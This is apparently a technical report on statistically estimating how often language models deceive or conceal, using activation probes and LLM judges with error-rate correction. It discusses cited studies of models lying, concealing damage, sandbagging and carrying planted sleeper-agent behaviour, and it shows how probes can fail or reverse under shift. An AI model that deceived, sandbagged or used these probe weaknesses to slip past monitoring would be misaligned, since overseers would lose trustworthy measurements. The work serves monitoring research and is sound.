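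Outside assessors can also be restricted in what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's own research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions freely. At OpenAI, outside assessors were still waiting for contracts in October, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

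An evaluator could estimate prevalence or risk without reading any conversations, because the formulas use only flags and scores. Company staff could draw the sample, run the probe and the grader, and hand over the results. The evaluator would then have to check that the draw was random and that staff ran the agreed probe on every sampled input.

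## What if the probe's error rates are not known exactly?

To correct a flag rate, an evaluator needs the probe's sensitivity and specificity. Nobody knows these exactly, so the evaluator has to estimate them on a calibration set, which consists of inputs whose status is already known. If the set has n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the estimated sensitivity α̂₁ is the share of positives that the probe flags, and the estimated specificity α̂₀ is the share of negatives that it does not flag.

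Chance affects these estimates too. A probe whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 could easily have a measured specificity of 0.93 when tested on 100 negatives. In the 1,000-input example, where the probe flags 18% of inputs, the corrected prevalence would then be (0.18 − 0.07) / 0.83, or about 13%, when the true figure is 10%.

### How the errors add up

Write e for the error in the estimated flag rate, e₀ for the error in the specificity and e₁ for the error in the sensitivity. Putting the estimates into the correction and subtracting the true prevalence gives, exactly,

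p̂ − p = (e + (1 − p)·e₀ − p·e₁) / γ̂

where γ̂ is the measured probe quality, α̂₀ + α̂₁ − 1. An evaluator who overrates the specificity expects too few false alarms and mistakes the surplus for triggers. False alarms come only from inputs without the property, so this error counts in proportion to 1 − p. Overrating the sensitivity makes the estimate too low, in proportion to p.

The three errors come from separate samples, so their variances add. A proportion x measured on n independent inputs has a variance of x(1 − x)/n. As long as γ̂ is close to γ, the variance of p̂ is therefore approximately

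[q(1 − q)/m + p²α₁(1 − α₁)/n₁ + (1 − p)²α₀(1 − α₀)/n₀] / γ²

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

Only the first term contains m, so more deployment samples shrink that term and leave the other two as they were. For the probe in the example, the 95% intervals are:

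| Positives and negatives, each | 1,153 deployment samples | Unlimited deployment samples |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | ±7.2 points | ±6.7 points |
| **1,000** | ±3.5 points | ±2.1 points |
| **10,000** | ±2.9 points | ±0.7 points |
| **Rates known exactly** | ±2.8 points | 0 |

With 100 of each, even a complete record of deployment leaves the evaluator short of the 5-point tolerance.

Dividing the labels better between negatives and positives reduces the margin of error a little. At a prevalence of 10% and with unlimited deployment samples, labelling 180 negatives and 20 positives gives ±5.2 points, compared with ±6.7 for 100 of each. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten inputs of each kind first, then using the provisional error rates and the flag rate to decide how to divide the rest.

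These intervals are approximate and can be badly wrong when there are few labels. If a probe raises no false alarms on 100 negatives, its measured specificity is 1 and the last term becomes zero. But a probe with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also raise none on 100 negatives about one time in twenty. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each half of the calibration set.

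Srivastava gives a guarantee only for known error rates, but the exact formula above leads to one for measured rates. If each of the three estimates is off by at most s, the error in p̂ is at most 2s/(γ − 2s). For γ = 0.8, an s of 0.019 keeps this below 5 percentage points. If each estimate has a third of the 5% failure probability, then by Hoeffding's inequality 6,598 deployment inputs, 6,598 positives and 6,598 negatives are enough. With known rates, 1,153 deployment inputs were enough.

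### Rare properties need many negatives

Suppose the prevalence is 0.1% and the probe has a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.9. It flags about 1.09% of inputs, and more than nine in ten of those flags are false alarms. An evaluator who believes the specificity is 0.995 will estimate the prevalence at 0.66%, and one who believes it is 0.985 will estimate it at −0.46%. An error of half a percentage point in the specificity therefore shifts the estimate by more than five times the true prevalence. The same error in the sensitivity changes the estimate by less than 1%.

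To pin this prevalence to within 0.05 points at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

n₀ ≈ 1.96² × (1 − p)² × α₀(1 − α₀) / (γ² × 0.0005²)

which is roughly 190,000 labelled negatives. That assumes unlimited deployment samples. If the evaluator collects only as many deployment inputs as negatives, they need about 400,000 of each. A hundred positives are plenty, because they use up less than 2% of the allowed variance. Raising the specificity to 0.999 would cut the 190,000 negatives to about 19,000.

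Dobi and colleagues came to the same conclusion at Pinterest. They choose the size of their labelled validation set mainly by how many negatives it will contain, and they tune the labelling model's prompt to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. They also draw the validation posts by the same weighted sampling as the daily estimate. If posts with many views are harder to judge, an ordinary test set would give the wrong error rates for a metric that counts views.

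Ordinary traffic can supply plenty of negatives if the evaluator removes the 1 input in 1,000 that has the property. Otherwise, the measured false-alarm rate equals the flag rate, and the corrected prevalence is zero whatever the true prevalence is.

### When the correction wastes labels

An evaluator who can label deployment inputs reliably should label about 15,400 random ones and count the positives, rather than use 190,000 labels to estimate the probe's specificity. The precision would be the same, and no probe would be needed.

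Plain counting can be better at higher prevalences too. For the probe with both rates at 0.9, with unlimited probe readings and a calibration set drawn at random from deployment, Rogan and Gladen's correction needs 56% more labels than counting at a prevalence of 10%. It needs fewer only above a prevalence of about 17%. Chen and colleagues prove that, with such a calibration set and a large sample, even the original form of prediction-powered inference never has a larger variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction. The tuned form, PPI++, has a lower variance still.

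Rogan and Gladen's correction has the advantage that it can use labels collected outside deployment. Suppose half of the calibration inputs are triggers, because the evaluator made them that way, while a tenth of deployment inputs are. PPI++, tuned on the calibration set, estimates a prevalence of 24%, while Rogan and Gladen's correction gives the right answer, 10%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased under such shifts if the true error rates are the same in calibration and deployment, which is a substantial condition. Fiedler shows that the two methods are closely related, since PPI++ becomes Rogan and Gladen's correction when λ is set to 1/γ.

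Deployment inputs are rarely labelled for a hidden state, so an evaluator who wants to estimate its prevalence will usually have to calibrate the probe on inputs from elsewhere and accept the large number of labels this requires.

### Tests on language models used as judges

Researchers have recently tested the correction on language models that act as judges. The statistical problem is the same, but these judges read text rather than activations, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often probes err.

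In January 2026, Chen and colleagues compared several estimators on simulated data. Each run had 2,000 items, and people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The prevalence ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. Intervals based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts often missed the true prevalence. Rogan and Gladen's intervals contained it at about the intended rate or more often, but when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, they were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

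The same researchers then used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They took 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the votes. In the calibration samples they report, γ was between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, each using a tenth of the votes for calibration, Rogan and Gladen's 90% intervals always contained the true win rate, but their average widths were 0.76 to 0.96 out of a possible 1.

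The intervals from PPI++ and two equivalent methods were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Averaging the 41 to 49 human votes without the judge would have given a width of about 0.25 by the normal approximation, so nearly all the information came from the human labels.

Fiedler studied what happens as γ falls, in a paper from May 2026. Two judges read the reasoning that a smaller model had written for questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served for calibration. Here is how one judge, Mistral Large, did on answers by Gemma 3 12B:

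| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured γ** | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| **True accuracy** | 74% | 77% |
| **Rogan–Gladen, 95% interval** | 59% to 83% | 0% to 100% |
| **PPI++ with the same labels, 95% interval** | 70% to 78% | 76% to 86% |

In biology, the interval for γ ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the judge was better than chance, and the correction divided by a number that might be zero.

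Using error rates from another model made the correction worse. Fiedler also corrected the biology verdicts on Gemma with rates measured on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, which the same judge assessed much more accurately. The interval shrank to between 0% and 44% and excluded the true 77%. The corrected figures put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, although it was 5 points ahead. With an interval from 0% to 100%, readers can at least see that the estimate is uninformative. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and γ, each with its own interval, alongside any corrected estimate.

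*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for scarce labels, which is to estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together while restricting the error rates to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all inputs as one group. A version that also groups inputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The method introduces some bias in exchange for the lower error, so it is more suitable for getting a good estimate than for providing a guarantee.

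### A judge that raised no alarms

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which the correction had no flags to adjust. The authors' company runs an agent that takes food and drink orders, and an automated gate is supposed to catch bad conversations. The gate flagged none of the 100 generated test conversations in a batch, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

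If a gate flags nothing, the corrected prevalence is zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this result cannot put any limit on the true rate without independent human data.

The missing figure is the probe's sensitivity, the share of bad conversations it catches. Suppose the probe flags none of 100 conversations. If it is known to catch 90% of bad conversations, the earlier formula for a sample without flags gives an upper limit of about 3.3% on the rate of bad conversations, at 95% confidence. The limit rises to 15% if the probe is known to catch only 20%, and the sample sets no upper limit if the probe may catch none.

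In 125 of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug. But the gate never used these notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator should therefore calibrate the whole system that produces the flags, including the threshold and the surrounding software, not just the classifier.

### Where labels for a hidden state come from

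So far, we have assumed that the calibration labels are correct, but human labels are imperfect even for defects that anyone can see in a transcript. When Zhang and colleagues had two people check the same 80 conversations independently, one flagged 15 and the other 9, with only 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three reviewers agreed better with expert labels than a single reviewer did.

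Nobody can look at a list of activations and see that a model is concealing something. The evaluator has to produce the state deliberately or infer it from something else, and either can put wrong labels in the calibration set. Suppose a share r of the supposed negatives really have the property, and a share s of the supposed positives lack it. If the probe responds to mislabelled inputs as it does to others of their true kind, the measured specificity is α₀ − rγ and the measured sensitivity is α₁ − sγ. With unlimited data, the corrected prevalence then settles at

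(p − r) / (1 − r − s)

Hidden positives among the negatives lower the estimated prevalence by their share, r, so if r is 0.1%, a true prevalence of 0.1% is estimated as zero. Wrong labels among the positives only scale the estimate up. If 30% of the supposed positives lack the property, a true prevalence of 10% is estimated as 14%.

The easiest way to get labels is to tell the model to lie in one set of prompts and to be honest in another, then label each input by its instruction. This can produce thousands of examples, but a label is wrong whenever the model doesn't do as it was told. The model may refuse to lie, which adds to s, or say something it represents as false in the honest set, which adds to r. Even if it always obeys, a model that states a falsehood on request isn't trying to mislead the person who asked, and the probe may be detecting the request itself. Its sensitivity to unprompted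 lies could then be much lower than its sensitivity on the calibration set.

Training a model to have the property gives cleaner labels. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the evaluator can tell from the year in the prompt whether the hidden behaviour should be active, and from the generated code whether it was, so both r and s can be small. But the researchers warned that a planted property may be easier to detect than one that develops without such training. If so, the measured sensitivity is too high, which makes the corrected prevalence too low and a clean record look more reassuring than it is.

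A third source of labels is later discovery. A reviewer might find a flaw in code that the model called safe, or someone might find in the logs that an agent had read the answers to its test. These labels come from real use, but they are based on outcomes, so a flaw that the model merely overlooked may be mislabelled as concealment. If the model conceals something successfully, nobody discovers it, and the input enters the calibration set as a negative.

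With this last error, the formula may return only the share of inputs on which investigators have already found concealment. Suppose the model conceals something on 10% of inputs, and investigators later uncover half of these cases. About 5.3% of the remaining inputs are then undiscovered concealments. Putting r = 0.053 and s = 0 into the formula gives a corrected prevalence of 5%, the share already uncovered. The same happens at any prevalence, and for any probe with γ above zero, if the probe responds in the same way to discovered and undiscovered cases.

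Investigators can still use the probe to decide which inputs to re-examine. In 1,000 such inputs, a probe with both rates at 0.9 would flag about 135 of the 950 supposed negatives. About 45 of those flagged, or one in three, would be undiscovered concealments, compared with one in nineteen among all the supposed negatives. Re-examining the flagged inputs would correct many labels, if a closer look can establish which ones are concealments.

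### Choosing the best of many probes

Developers usually fit several probes, varying the layer, training set and type of classifier, and keep the one that does best. If they use the same calibration set to choose the probe and to estimate its error rates, the estimates will tend to be too low, because the chosen probe did well on that set partly by chance.

If 100 probes all have a specificity of 0.99 and make their errors independently, each should raise about 10 false alarms on 1,000 negatives. The one with the fewest will typically raise only about 3, for a measured specificity of 0.997. An evaluator who used that figure for the property with a prevalence of 0.1% would estimate its prevalence at 0.88%, nearly nine times the true value. Probes fitted to similar data make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller in practice.

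Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound limit the damage even in the worst case. With probability at least 1 − η, the measured specificities of all K probes lie within

√(ln(2K/η) / (2n₀))

of their true values. For a single probe, the logarithm is ln(2/η), so choosing among K adds ln K to it. At η = 0.05, choosing among 768 probes, the number that Khatri trained, takes 2.8 times as many negatives as measuring one probe to the same precision. The same holds for sensitivity and the number of positives.

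Choosing a threshold is also a selection, but an evaluator who relies on Hoeffding's bound can try any number of thresholds on one probe without needing more labels. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, bounds the estimation error at every threshold of one score simultaneously, and its bound is the same as Hoeffding's for a single threshold.

The usual remedy is to choose the probe and its threshold on one part of the labelled inputs, then measure the error rates on a part that played no role in the choice. The ln K term disappears because only one probe is measured on the second part. This works only once, because an evaluator who dislikes the result and measures another probe on the same inputs is then using those inputs to choose the probe.

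Fresh labels also don't remove the bias from running several probes on deployment data and reporting the lowest prevalence estimate. To avoid this bias, the evaluator has to choose a probe before seeing its deployment flags.

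## What must the hidden property be like for this to work?

A good calibration set shows how often a probe errs on the calibration inputs. Whether the corrected flag rate then measures anything in deployment depends on the property itself. Srivastava limits his theorem to latent states with two values and to evaluators who have deployment samples, and he leaves richer states to future work. His definitions and formulas imply several more conditions. In full, the property has to be like this:

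1. It has exactly two values.
2. Every input has one of those values.
3. The probe can read it, so γ is above 0.
4. The probe's error rates are the same in deployment as on the calibration set.
5. The average loss depends on whether the property is present, not on which kind of it is present.

The condition on losses matters only to an evaluator who estimates risk by combining a prevalence with losses measured elsewhere. Simply averaging the scores of deployment outputs requires none of the five conditions. Deception is a useful test case because it makes all five harder to meet.

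### More than two states

A model can deceive by stating something false (fabrication) or by leaving out something important (omission). Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that returns one of three answers: fabrication, omission or honest. Two error rates can't describe such a probe. It needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the probe returns each answer for each true state. Here is an invented one:

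| | Honest response | Omission | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe returns "honest"** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Probe returns "omission"** | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Probe returns "fabrication"** | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Suppose 1,000 deployment responses include 900 honest ones, 80 omissions and 20 fabrications. On average the probe returns "honest" 820 times, "omission" 93 times and "fabrication" 87 times. If M is the matrix, π the list of true shares and q the list of observed shares, then

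q = Mπ, and therefore π = M⁻¹q

With two states, this is Rogan and Gladen's correction.

This matrix is simple enough to invert by hand. Counting omission and fabrication together gives the familiar probe with both rates at 0.9 and 180 flags, so 10% of the responses are deceptive. The probe returns "omission" 6 more times than "fabrication", which is a tenth of the true difference. The true difference is therefore 60, so the 100 deceptive responses consist of 80 omissions and 20 fabrications.

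But chance typically moves the observed difference by about 13 from one batch to the next. If the probe had returned "fabrication" for six of the responses it labelled "omission", the evaluator would have estimated 20 omissions and 80 fabrications. By the normal approximation, the evaluator needs about 7,000 responses to estimate the prevalence of omissions to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with about 350 to estimate the prevalence of deception as a whole with the same precision. If the probe labelled 85% of each kind correctly and confused the two only 5% of the time, about 240 responses would be enough for omissions.

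This depends on the matrix's smallest singular value, σ, which has the same role as γ in the two-state case. It is the factor by which the matrix shrinks the differences it shrinks most. Here σ is 0.1, so the correction can make an error in the observed shares up to ten times as large.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves a bound on the squared error that holds for any number of states and grows with 1/σ². If the classifier cannot tell two states apart at all, σ is 0 and the method fails. Their version of the matrix also reflects how common each state is in the calibration set, so a rare state there lowers σ even for a perfect classifier. For a different estimator, *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives an error bound roughly proportional to the square root of k/n, where k is the number of states and n the number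 of samples. Other things being equal, twice as many states therefore require about twice as many samples to keep the same bound.

An evaluator can sometimes fix a bad confusion matrix by computing it from the classifier's probabilities instead of its final answers. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the result a soft confusion matrix. For example, a probe might return "omission" for both kinds of deception but give "fabrication" a higher probability when the response is a fabrication. The probabilities would then contain some information about the split between the two kinds, even though the final answers contain none.

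A correction matrix cannot account for a state that is missing from the calibration set. Luikham originally planned to study distortion as well, but had difficulty getting the model to distort facts without instructing it to. If a deployed model did distort facts, the correction would distribute those responses among the three states in the calibration set.

### Properties that come in degrees

A response can also be slightly or thoroughly deceptive. For a test on political censorship, *Telling FIBS* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score a Qwen model's responses from 0 to 100 for deception, and kept only those that scored above 90 or below 10. Another of its tests kept an exam question only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, similarly removed every response that their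 labelling model marked as ambiguous.

Responses with middle scores still occur in deployment, even though dropping them is reasonable for finding out whether a probe works at all. Suppose 5% of deployment responses score above 90, 10% fall between 10 and 90, and 85% score below 10. A probe flags 95% of the highest group, half of the middle group and 1% of the lowest, so its flag rate is 10.6%. Correcting that rate with error rates measured only on the two extremes gives a prevalence of 10.2%. This falls between the share of thoroughly deceptive responses (5%) and the share of at least partly deceptive ones (15%), because the correction counts each middle response as about half a case. A probe that had the same results on the extremes but flagged only a fifth of the middle group would give a corrected prevalence of 7.0% for the same traffic.

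An evaluator can make the property binary by choosing a cut-off, say 50, and including middle responses in the calibration set. The estimate is then the prevalence of responses above 50. A cut-off of 30 would give a higher prevalence, and neither figure would be wrong, so the evaluator has to report the cut-off with the estimate.

A cut-off does not make the error rates stable, however. Probes will presumably make most of their mistakes on responses close to the cut-off, so sensitivity and specificity depend on how common those responses are. If they are more common in deployment than in calibration, sensitivity and specificity will probably both be lower in deployment.

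### States that develop over a long run

Srivastava defines z as a function of the input, so the same input always has the same z. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may lie in one reply to a prompt and not in the next. The evaluator can easily handle this by treating the prompt and reply together as one input.

Agents are a harder case because an agent may work honestly for an hour, break something, and conceal the damage for the next few steps. The evaluator then has to decide whether to sample steps or whole runs. Suppose each run has 50 steps, one run in ten contains some concealment, and the concealment lasts five steps. The prevalence is 10% of runs but 1% of steps. The share of runs is more useful for estimating how many tasks to re-examine, and the share of steps for estimating how much of the agent's work is affected.

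The choice of unit also changes the probe's error rates. Suppose a probe reads single steps with a specificity of 0.99, and an evaluator flags a run if the probe flags any of its steps. If false alarms are independent, an honest run of 50 steps has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing, and an honest run of 100 steps has about a 37% chance. An evaluator who calibrated on the shorter runs and then monitored the longer ones would estimate that about 40% of the longer runs contained concealment, even if none did.

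Sampling single steps avoids this dependence on length, but long runs then count for more than short ones. If an evaluator takes many steps from the same run, the samples are also no longer independent, as with many inputs from one user.

### When the error rates do not carry over

Statisticians call it label shift when only the property's prevalence differs between calibration and deployment. Inputs with the property then look the same in both places, and so do inputs without it, so the error rates stay the same. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a classifier that reads chest X-rays. It flags about 0.1% of patients as having pneumonia in August, in line with the true rate, and 5% in January.

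If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the higher flag rate means there is an outbreak, and the correction gives its size. But a new X-ray machine that blurs the images could also raise the flag rate to 5%, and the flags would look the same. An evaluator using a probe faces the same ambiguity after any change to the model, the prompts or the users.

Yoo and Skapars tested how well probes work after such a change. They trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied it to two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on the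 sandbagging dataset.

Probes trained directly on each of the three datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe weighted the wrong patterns. Error rates measured on role-plays would be weak evidence of this probe's performance on sandbagging.

Luikham's three-way probe shows that a perfect calibration can mislead. The probe was trained on deception ordered by a prompt, and it classified every held-out response of that type correctly. Luikham then applied it to deception that the model had a reason to engage in but was not ordered to produce. The probe still recognised 99.5% of honest responses, but only 39.3% of omissions and 16.4% of fabrications. An evaluator who calibrated on ordered deception would have found no errors in the confusion matrix and so would have left the probe's counts uncorrected.

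Using two classes instead of three helped. The sensitivity and specificity of the best two-way probe trained on ordered deception averaged 0.893 on unordered deception, which corresponds to a γ of 0.79. Training on unordered deception also carried over much better, with a three-way probe classifying at least 92% of each type correctly on ordered deception. These results come from one model, and a language model labelled the unordered responses.

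### Different kinds of deception

Even if each kind of deception looks the same everywhere, a change in the mix of kinds will change the probe's sensitivity. Suppose a probe catches 95% of crude lies but only 30% of subtle ones, and has a specificity of 0.99. In the calibration set, 90% of the lies are crude, so the measured sensitivity is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885

In deployment only 30% of lies are crude, and the sensitivity drops to

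0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.495

If the model lies on 10% of deployment inputs, the probe flags 5.85% of them. The evaluator, who believes that γ is 0.875, calculates (0.0585 − 0.01) / 0.875, or about 5.5%. As long as the specificity holds, the estimate settles at

p × (γ in deployment) / (γ in calibration)

which here is 0.485/0.875, or 55%, of the true prevalence. More samples only make the evaluator surer of 5.5%. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for any number of states. When the inputs within a class change, its error bound gains a term that does not shrink as the samples grow.

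An evaluator who knows the probe's sensitivity to each kind of lie, but not the mix, can still give a range for the prevalence. A flag rate of 5.85% would mean a prevalence of 5.2% if every lie in deployment were crude, and 16.7% if every lie were subtle. This range is wide, and it depends on the evaluator having thought of every kind of lie.

Real deception probes vary this much from one kind of deception to another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe on a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, each followed by the same factual statement. The standard pair told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The probe trained on that pair had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset of straightforward lies and 0.374 on MASK questions, which pressure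 the model to lie about facts it knows.

They then looked for a single probe that would do better across all ten datasets. The one with the best average in validation raised the mean AUROC by only 0.032, from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from a set in which each probe targeted one type of deception, raised it by 0.108. That larger gain is somewhat inflated, because they chose each probe by its results on the same dataset. In a fairer test on artificial examples, where the type of deception was known in advance, the probe for that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

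Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, far more than anything else about the training. The layer explained 2.7% and the facts in the training statements 2.5%. The researchers conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and use probes made for those kinds. Some kinds with different names may be the same, though, because probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, white lies and two other types gave closely correlated scores (0.84 to 0.97).

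Using several probes can also repair the prevalence estimate. Suppose a second probe in the example catches 30% of crude lies and 95% of subtle ones, again with a specificity of 0.99. It flags 8.45% of deployment inputs. Writing a for the share of inputs with crude lies and b for the share with subtle ones, the two flag rates give

0.94a + 0.29b = 0.0485

0.29a + 0.94b = 0.0745

The solution is a = 3% and b = 7%, which add up to the correct 10%. A third kind of lie that neither probe recognised would still go undetected.

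Some kinds of deception can do more harm than others, so a change in the mix also changes the average loss per lie. Suppose a crude lie has a loss of 0.2, a subtle one 0.8, and an honest response 0. The average loss per lie is then 0.26 in the calibration mix and 0.62 in deployment. With a true prevalence of 10%, the true risk is 0.062. An evaluator who used the correct prevalence but the calibration loss would report 0.026. One who also used the prevalence estimate of 5.5% would report 0.014, less than a quarter of the true risk.

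### A truth probe that may not read the truth

In all these examples, the probe at least responds to the right property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes how a probe can pass every test on its calibration data while responding to something else.

In the experiment's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, so the probe can't succeed just by predicting which letter comes next. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to every rival in the evaluation, then trained linear probes to read the true bit from the activations just before the answer.

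A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on a mixture of allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

With allies, the answer the model is supposed to give always matches the true bit. A truth probe therefore has the same training labels as a probe for this prescribed answer, and the data cannot show which of the two it has learned. With rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

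Despite the low score, the mixed probe shows that in this game the model still represented the truth and had not learned to hide it. But the mixed probe trained on about twice as many examples, so the mixture may not be the only reason it did better. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may also be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, where the model had to work the bit out, Jayabahu found no model that deceived reliably. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which an evaluator may not have.

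Training on allies does not always produce a probe that reverses on rivals. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. Validation on allies doesn't indicate which result to expect. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B that both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

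An evaluator might build a lie detector from a truth probe by flagging every answer that differs from the probe's reading. If the probe follows the prescribed answer, its reading matches the model's answer both when the model tells an ally the truth and when it lies to a rival, so the detector never flags anything. Its specificity on a calibration set of allies is 1, but its sensitivity to lies is 0, and so is γ.

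Mixing contexts in training reduces this risk but does not remove it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones. They included prompts that declared an "opposite day", on which the model should answer wrongly, so that the probes would not simply follow the expected answer. They then had the model process two ready-made conversations, one in which an AI talks about its own consciousness and one in which an AI makes claims about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

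The probe still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it rated false answers as more factual than true ones. In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories presented openly as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs. They tested only a few conversations. But an evaluator who calibrated this probe on general questions, even in the middle of these conversations, would have missed the reversal.

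### When γ is negative

A reversed probe has a negative γ, so its flag rate falls as the prevalence rises.

In the 1,000-input example, the probe flags 18% of inputs. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the prevalence is 10%. But if both rates have dropped to 0.1 in deployment, so that γ is −0.8, a prevalence of 90% gives the same flag rate, 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18. Each independently drawn input then has the same chance of being flagged in either case, so the flags have the same distribution at every sample size. Testing a million more inputs would estimate the flag rate more precisely but still not show whether the prevalence is 10% or 90%.

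A milder reversal can make a deceptive model look honest. Suppose the specificity stays at 0.9 but the sensitivity in deployment is only 0.05. When the model deceives on 10% of inputs, the flag rate is 9.5% and the corrected prevalence is −0.6%, which an evaluator would probably attribute to chance. When it deceives on half of all inputs, the corrected prevalence is −3.1%. With a very large sample, the evaluator could tell that the flag rate is below the 10% expected without deception, but not why, because a model that never deceives would produce the same flag rate if the specificity were slightly better than the calibration suggested.

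This can happen without any unusual training. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on MASK questions. The average of γ over all false-alarm rates equals the AUROC minus one half, so here it was about −0.13. An evaluator who calibrated the same probe on straightforward lies would have thought it excellent.

Rogan and Gladen's correction can handle a negative γ, but only if the evaluator knows the sign. Srivastava assumes that γ is positive, and the deployment flags cannot confirm this. Labelled inputs from deployment could, and a few would be enough to detect a strong reversal. A probe with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags about nine out of ten deceptive inputs, while one with a sensitivity of 0.1 flags about one. But even ten reliable labels may be hard to get for a hidden state. A model that meets all five conditions may also stop meeting them if someone later trains it against the probe.

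## How accurate are probes on real language models?

Few papers on probes report sensitivity and specificity. Most report an AUROC, which summarizes a probe's results across all thresholds in one number. To get a sample size from an AUROC, an evaluator first has to work out what probe quality, γ, that AUROC allows.

### From AUROC to probe quality

The AUROC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. It is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a probe's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Since γ is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, the best γ a probe can reach is the maximum height of its curve above the diagonal. Curves with the same area can have different maximum heights, so converting an AUROC to the best γ exactly requires an assumption about the scores.

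The usual assumption is that the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. The difference between two random scores, one from each group, then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. This gives

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The best threshold is halfway between the two centres. Sensitivity and specificity both equal Φ(d/2) there, so

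best γ = 2Φ(d/2) − 1

An AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to a γ of 0.78, and an AUROC of 0.70 to a γ of only 0.29. Because the sample size grows with 1/γ², the first probe needs about 1.6 times as many samples as a perfect one, and the second about 12 times as many. In the table, the sample sizes come from Hoeffding's inequality for a tolerance of 5 percentage points and η = 0.05:

| AUROC | Best γ | Deployment inputs | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
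|---|---|---|---|
| **0.987** | 0.88 | 940 | 79% |
| **0.96** | 0.78 | 1,200 | 56% |
| **0.90** | 0.64 | 1,830 | 30% |
| **0.80** | 0.45 | 3,670 | 13% |
| **0.70** | 0.29 | 8,820 | 6% |

The last column is more relevant for rare properties, where false alarms are the main problem. A probe with a high AUROC of 0.96 still misses 44% of positives if the evaluator allows a false-alarm rate of only 1%.

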